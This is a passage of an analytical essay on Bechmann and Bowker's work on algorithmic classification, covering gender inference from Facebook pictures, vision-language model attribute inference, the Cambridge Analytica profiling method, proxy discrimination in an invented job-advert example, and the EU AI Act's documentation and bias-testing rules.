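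A high confidence threshold would create a different kind of residual category, made up of everyone whose score falls below it. This would probably prevent some wrong labels, but the father with the baby pictures would still be mislabeled if his score for "woman" were above the threshold.

When the lab removed profile pictures, it also lost everyone who had uploaded nothing else, which was 59 of the 456 men (13 percent) but only 25 of the 511 women (5 percent). Men who rarely post are therefore missing from the second run, and they may well post different things from men who post often. Bechmann's *Inequality in Posting Behaviour Over Time* (2019), a study of 922 Danish Facebook users, found that posting also differed by age.

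In Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019), which dealt with the people shown in pictures rather than the people who uploaded them, some models were better at identifying men and others at identifying women, depending on the pictures they were trained on.

The lab also chose a pretrained network, Inception v3, which had learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of web pictures that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled. In *Keeping It Real* (2017), Bechmann had already tested how well this training worked on social media pictures, using about 165 from her own Facebook albums. She compared Inception v3, without further training, with commercial systems from Google and a startup called Clarifai. She and an assistant labelled the pictures by hand, then checked whether each system's most confident labels meant the same as theirs. Clarifai's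 labels matched the hand labels for 36 percent of the pictures, Google Vision's for 27 percent and Inception v3's for 25 percent.

These scores are weak evidence about today's systems, and they were low partly because Bechmann marked strictly. She accepted generic labels such as "indoor" only if they captured what gave the picture its meaning. Inception v3 correctly suggested "book jacket" for a photograph of a book cover, but Bechmann objected that she had posted the picture to show which book she was reading. Her ground truth depended on what mattered to the uploader, which nobody had trained these systems to recognise.

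Inception v3 made its most consistent errors on pictures of children, and in one case labelled the drawers in the background instead of the child. Bechmann suspected that the training data contained few children. This weakness is more relevant to the gender experiment, where the network has to interpret family albums, though retraining on Facebook pictures might correct it.

She remained interested in Inception v3 because it could run on the university's own servers, while the commercial systems required her to upload pictures to a company. This may be why the lab used it for the 2019 case. If so, the lab accepted the lowest-scoring network to protect its participants' privacy, a good reason that a list of technical settings would leave out.

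### What newer models infer

Many researchers now use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and can answer questions about a picture without special training for the task. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, tested several on Reddit pictures, most of which showed no people. OpenAI's GPT-4V identified the uploader's sex correctly in 94.5 percent of cases, and Google's Gemini-Pro in 52.3 percent. Comparing GPT-4V's result with AlexNet's 55 percent exaggerates the progress, because the researchers kept only pictures from which a human labeller could tell the answer. Gemini-Pro often replied that it couldn't infer anyone's sex from a picture without a person in it. The researchers attributed this to limited ability, but it would often be the best answer for a random Facebook picture.

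In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten personal photographs from each of 251 volunteers. With a single prompt, four leading models of the time identified the volunteers' sex with 83 to 91 percent accuracy. A random album might be harder, because the volunteers had picked photographs that hinted at their traits, and some had substituted similar public images for their own. Still, the models needed no labelled training set of Facebook users, so this kind of profiling is much easier to attempt than it was for Bechmann's lab.

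Newer models also make lopsided errors, though these don't always follow stereotypes. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied guesses about the person in the picture, not the uploader. They generated images of workers whose gender wasn't visible, such as faceless figures, and showed them to four fairly small open-weight models. Three of the models almost never mentioned a gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. But when asked to guess "male or female" in one word, all four called most of the hairdressers (88 to 97 percent) and babysitters (72 to 97 percent) male. In the United States, women hold more than 90 percent of the jobs in each occupation.

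So these models didn't simply repeat the stereotype. One noted that flower shops are "typically associated with women" and then guessed that the florist was a man. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured whether the models' internal processing of an image was closer to male or female words. For babysitters, it was sometimes closer to female words even though the model answered "male", and changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink weakened the association with male words. An audit of the open-ended descriptions alone would have found almost nothing wrong with three of the four models. The skew appeared once the prompt allowed only two answers, as Bechmann's experiment did from the start.

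## Accountability proposals and their later use

Bechmann and Bowker worry most about what they call "hyper-discrimination". The word plays on both the neutral sense of "discriminate", as when a shopper discriminates between apples and pears, and the unjust sense, as when an employer discriminates against women. In hyper-discrimination, a company uses data that already reflect social injustice to sort people into smaller and smaller groups, then treats each group differently. It often chooses the treatment through A/B testing, showing two versions of a message to randomly chosen people and keeping the one that works better.

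Bechmann and Bowker see two ways this can damage an election. The groups may be proxies for race or education, so a campaign treats voters differently along those lines without mentioning them. Or a group may consist of people especially easy to manipulate. Anti-discrimination law doesn't protect such people, but singling them out still undermines the equal footing on which citizens are supposed to vote.

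Campaigns have always concentrated on voters they think they can persuade, and a canvasser who skips the houses of firm opponents treats nobody unfairly. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, called digital campaigning a positive development because it can reach communities that traditional campaigns miss, provided people trust how parties use their data. Digital campaigning seems to differ in that neighbours can compare leaflets but don't see each other's feeds, so a party could promise them opposite things without either noticing.

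### The Cambridge Analytica case

Bechmann and Bowker use the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that used Facebook data to profile American voters. They describe this as unsupervised learning, which is mostly wrong. They also say the company deliberately left out categories such as race, gender and income, but there is little support for this.

For the underlying method they cite Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), which used data from 58,466 American volunteers. It worked in three steps:

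1. The researchers drew up a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 things that users had "liked" on Facebook. A cell held 1 if the user had liked the thing and 0 otherwise.
2. They compressed the columns into 100 summary scores per user with singular-value decomposition, a technique that exploits the fact that some Likes tend to occur together.
3. They took users whose traits they already knew and fitted a formula that predicted each trait from the scores.

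For age, the formula was

$$\text{age} = \alpha + \beta_1 C_1 + \beta_2 C_2 + \dots + \beta_{100} C_{100}$$

where $C_1$ to $C_{100}$ are a user's scores, and the software chooses $\alpha$ and the $\beta$s to bring the results as close as possible to the users' known ages. For traits with two values, such as gender, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a similar sum into a probability.

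The compression is unsupervised, since it uses no answers. But the predictions come from the last step, which is supervised.

The study supports Bechmann and Bowker's broader argument, because people had to produce the labels used to check the model's predictions. For ethnicity, the researchers sorted 7,000 users into "Caucasian", "African American" and "others" by looking at their profile pictures. Given one random user from each of the first two groups, the model could tell which was which 95 percent of the time. This figure excludes the "others", who made up 13 percent of the sample.

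Cambridge Analytica got its personality scores from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge whose work was inspired by this kind of research. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, some 250,000 to 270,000 people answered survey questions and let Kogan's app collect their Facebook data after it falsely promised not to take anything that identified them. The app also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan used supervised learning to train an algorithm to predict the survey-takers' personality traits from their Likes, then used it to score the friends, who had answered no questions. CBS News' *FTC finds Cambridge Analytica deceived Facebook users* reports that the commission later confirmed the complaint's allegations in a unanimous opinion.

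The company may then have used an unsupervised step. The ICO found that the company used predicted scores for traits such as partisanship to identify clusters of similar people whom it could target with political adverts. The ICO doesn't explain how the company formed the clusters.

The app collected gender and date of birth, and the company merged its Facebook data with voter files and demographic and consumer records. It may still have left gender out of some models, but it had the data to check whether its targeting disadvantaged women, and nobody seems to have had a reason to do so.

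Bechmann and Bowker write that the data let the company target voters more precisely and "potentially win over votes". The ICO's account, published a year and a half after their article, was more sceptical. According to the ICO, the company had mostly used standard, freely available software, its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data, and some of its staff doubted what its leaders were telling the public. The ICO couldn't determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

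Bechmann and Bowker's concern about people the law doesn't protect has better support. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm, placed Facebook adverts for Cambridge Analytica's parent company and for the Vote Leave campaign in Britain. According to the ICO, it worked on projects that sorted voters into "categories of persuadability". These categories are very close to the group Bechmann and Bowker had in mind, people receptive to campaign messages.

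### What the article proposes

Bechmann and Bowker want critics to focus less on getting access to code and more on having developers document their choices. Companies own their algorithms and can refuse access. An outsider who did read the code would see that a program offers two genders, but probably not why it does or what else the developers had considered.

Bechmann and Bowker also want accountability built in before release, an approach they call "value-accountability-by-design". They follow Joshua Kroll and colleagues, whose 2017 article "Accountable algorithms" disputed that publishing source code would solve the problem. Kroll and colleagues also criticised audits, the external tests that Christian Sandvig and colleagues had suggested in 2014, on the grounds that they come after the fact and that algorithms, users and circumstances change too quickly between tests for one result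 to serve as a benchmark for the next.

This means putting protected classes back into the data before development starts, so that developers can test for discrimination and adjust for it. They cannot run these tests on a "race-blind" or "gender-blind" system.

Bechmann and Bowker then propose using the machine to look for new groups that may need protection. This is their most original proposal and also the vaguest. They cite technical work on fairness tests but don't describe a procedure, and the obvious one, testing every combination of traits, would produce false positives. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations. If a developer tests each combination at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 51 will appear to face discrimination even if the system treats everyone alike. The developer would have to confirm the findings on fresh data, and somebody would still have to decide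 which of the remaining groups deserve protection.

### An invented advert

The case for restoring protected classes is easiest to see with numbers. In this invented example, a platform shows an advert for engineering jobs to 1,000 of 10,000 eligible users. That is 10 percent, which is normal for such adverts, so nothing looks wrong. The platform's model doesn't know anyone's gender, but it has learned to favour people who follow a motorsport page. An analyst then adds a gender column:

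| | Men who saw the advert | Women who saw the advert | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the page | 640 of 4,000 (16%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 800 of 5,000 (16%) |
| Don't follow it | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 160 of 4,000 (4%) | 200 of 5,000 (4%) |
| Total | 680 of 5,000 (13.6%) | 320 of 5,000 (6.4%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |

Women see the advert less than half as often as men. The model treats a man and a woman identically if both follow the page or neither does, so a platform could truthfully say that it ignores gender, even though following the page acts as a proxy for it. Whether this is unfair depends on the advert. It would be reasonable for race tickets, but following a motorsport page is weak evidence of whether someone can do an engineering job.

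The platform could forbid the model to use that page, but this may not help for long because other Likes carry much of the same information. Given a random man and a random woman, Kosinski and colleagues could tell which was which from their Likes 93 percent of the time. The useful Likes are not always obvious. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled as gay were connected with explicitly gay groups, so the model relied on popular pages such as Britney Spears's. After each change, the platform would need the gender column again to check whether the gap had closed.

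If the platform guessed the column instead, even an accurate-looking guess could mislead in either direction. In this example, guessing that everyone who follows the page is a man would be right for 80 percent of users, but the platform would then report display rates of 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, which exaggerates the gap. Another method with the same accuracy, whose mistakes were unrelated to who saw the advert, would give about 12.2 and 7.8 percent, which understates it. Real answers from users are therefore very useful.

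### More categories, selective records and outside checks

Bechmann and Bowker warn about the harm done by categories, but they also want more of them. Their theory is that nobody can avoid classifying people. If so, leaving out the gender column doesn't remove gender from the system and only makes its effects harder to find, as the invented advert shows. This argument doesn't settle which categories the column should contain. A column with two genders would reveal the gap in the advert example but, like the picture experiment, would have no place for anyone else.

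The same column could also help someone discriminate. An advertiser who knows which users are women can exclude them directly, without relying on a motorsport page. For ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, a leak could do more harm than a missed advert. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions of such traits could threaten a person's freedom or life. It would be sensible to have a separate team hold the sensitive column and use it only for tests. Bechmann and Bowker don't discuss such safeguards, and without them the proposal is hard to recommend for the most sensitive traits.

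Documentation has a different weakness because developers write it themselves. A company that discriminates on purpose is unlikely to document that it does so. Honest developers may also leave out choices that they didn't recognize as choices at the time. Even Bechmann and Bowker, who were trying to be open, misnamed one of their models.

The Cambridge Analytica investigation shows how poor records limit what investigators can learn. The ICO had legal powers that researchers lack, and it examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. But the company hadn't always kept accurate records of how it processed data, so investigators had to reconstruct its methods from what they found. Even then they couldn't answer the question most people cared about, whether the data had been used in a given campaign. If the company had been required to keep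 records, investigators could have compared them with the files and treated any missing or false record as a finding in itself.

People without a warrant can only audit a system from outside. Kroll and colleagues are right that a single audit goes out of date, but so does documentation whenever developers retrain a model, and outsiders can repeat an audit without relying on the company's honesty. In the invented example, asking 1,000 volunteers for their gender and whether they had seen the advert would probably reveal the gap, with no access to the model or its history. Showing that the motorsport page was responsible would require access to the inputs or the developers' records. Bechmann and Bowker say that their study of the work process supplements audits, which is better than treating the two as alternatives.

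### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a documentation duty much like the one Bechmann and Bowker wanted. This doesn't mean that its drafters had read the article, since others, including Lehr and Ohm, had already described the same stages of development. Before a "high-risk" system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, has to prepare technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Act, lists the contents. They include "the main classification choices" and correspond closely to the article's five steps:

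| Step in the article | What the provider has to describe under Annex IV |
|---|---|
| Defining the task | What the system optimises for, its expected output and the main classification choices |
| Choosing the data | Where the data came from, and how the provider obtained, selected and labelled them |
| Selecting the model | Any pre-trained systems, and how the provider used or modified them |
| Preparing the data | Data cleaning methods, such as the detection of outliers |
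| Training and deployment | Test results, potentially discriminatory impacts, accuracy for specific groups and later changes |

The annex doesn't define "classification choices", and a provider might read the phrase as a request for a list of output labels. But the same item also covers the reasons for key design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people the provider expects the system to be used on. A provider who took this seriously would have to explain a decision to use only two genders.

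Most systems on social media fall outside the duty. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* sets out one route into the high-risk category, which covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The other route is a list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. The list includes placing targeted job adverts, so it would probably cover the invented example. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, except for tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as those that help to organise a campaign. A firm that only sorted voters into groups might try to rely on that exception. Ranking ordinary posts in a News Feed, which is mainly what Bechmann and Bowker had in mind when they complained that amplification was almost unregulated, isn't on the list.

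Bechmann and Bowker's own experiments would also be exempt from the AI Act, which doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The exemption appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the text.

As of December 2026, the documentation duty has not taken effect. It was due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the EU postponed it through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amendment's official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment leaves Annex IV unchanged but simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized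 companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore release a job-advert system in late 2027 and not have to provide documentation for years. How long such exemptions last will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant design change.

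Once the records exist, they will mainly serve regulators. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain them through the authority that supervises the market. The article doesn't give that right to researchers or to the people a system has sorted, who will still have to rely on audits.

The Act comes closest to the proposal about protected classes in its rules on sensitive data. European data protection law normally restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and political opinions. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities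 recommended keeping the requirement that such use be strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The final text includes that requirement.

Article 4a also includes safeguards that Bechmann and Bowker left out. The organisation has to show that other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be adequate. It must restrict and record access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A platform would need this permission to test the engineering advert for an ethnicity gap but not for a gender gap, because sex isn't one of the special categories. Ordinary data protection rules would still apply to the gender test.

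The high-risk rules will require providers to look for bias. Under Article 4a, the new permission creates no such obligation for other systems. A platform may collect data on its users' ethnicity to find out whether its feed treats some of them worse, but it may also choose not to collect this data and so never find out.
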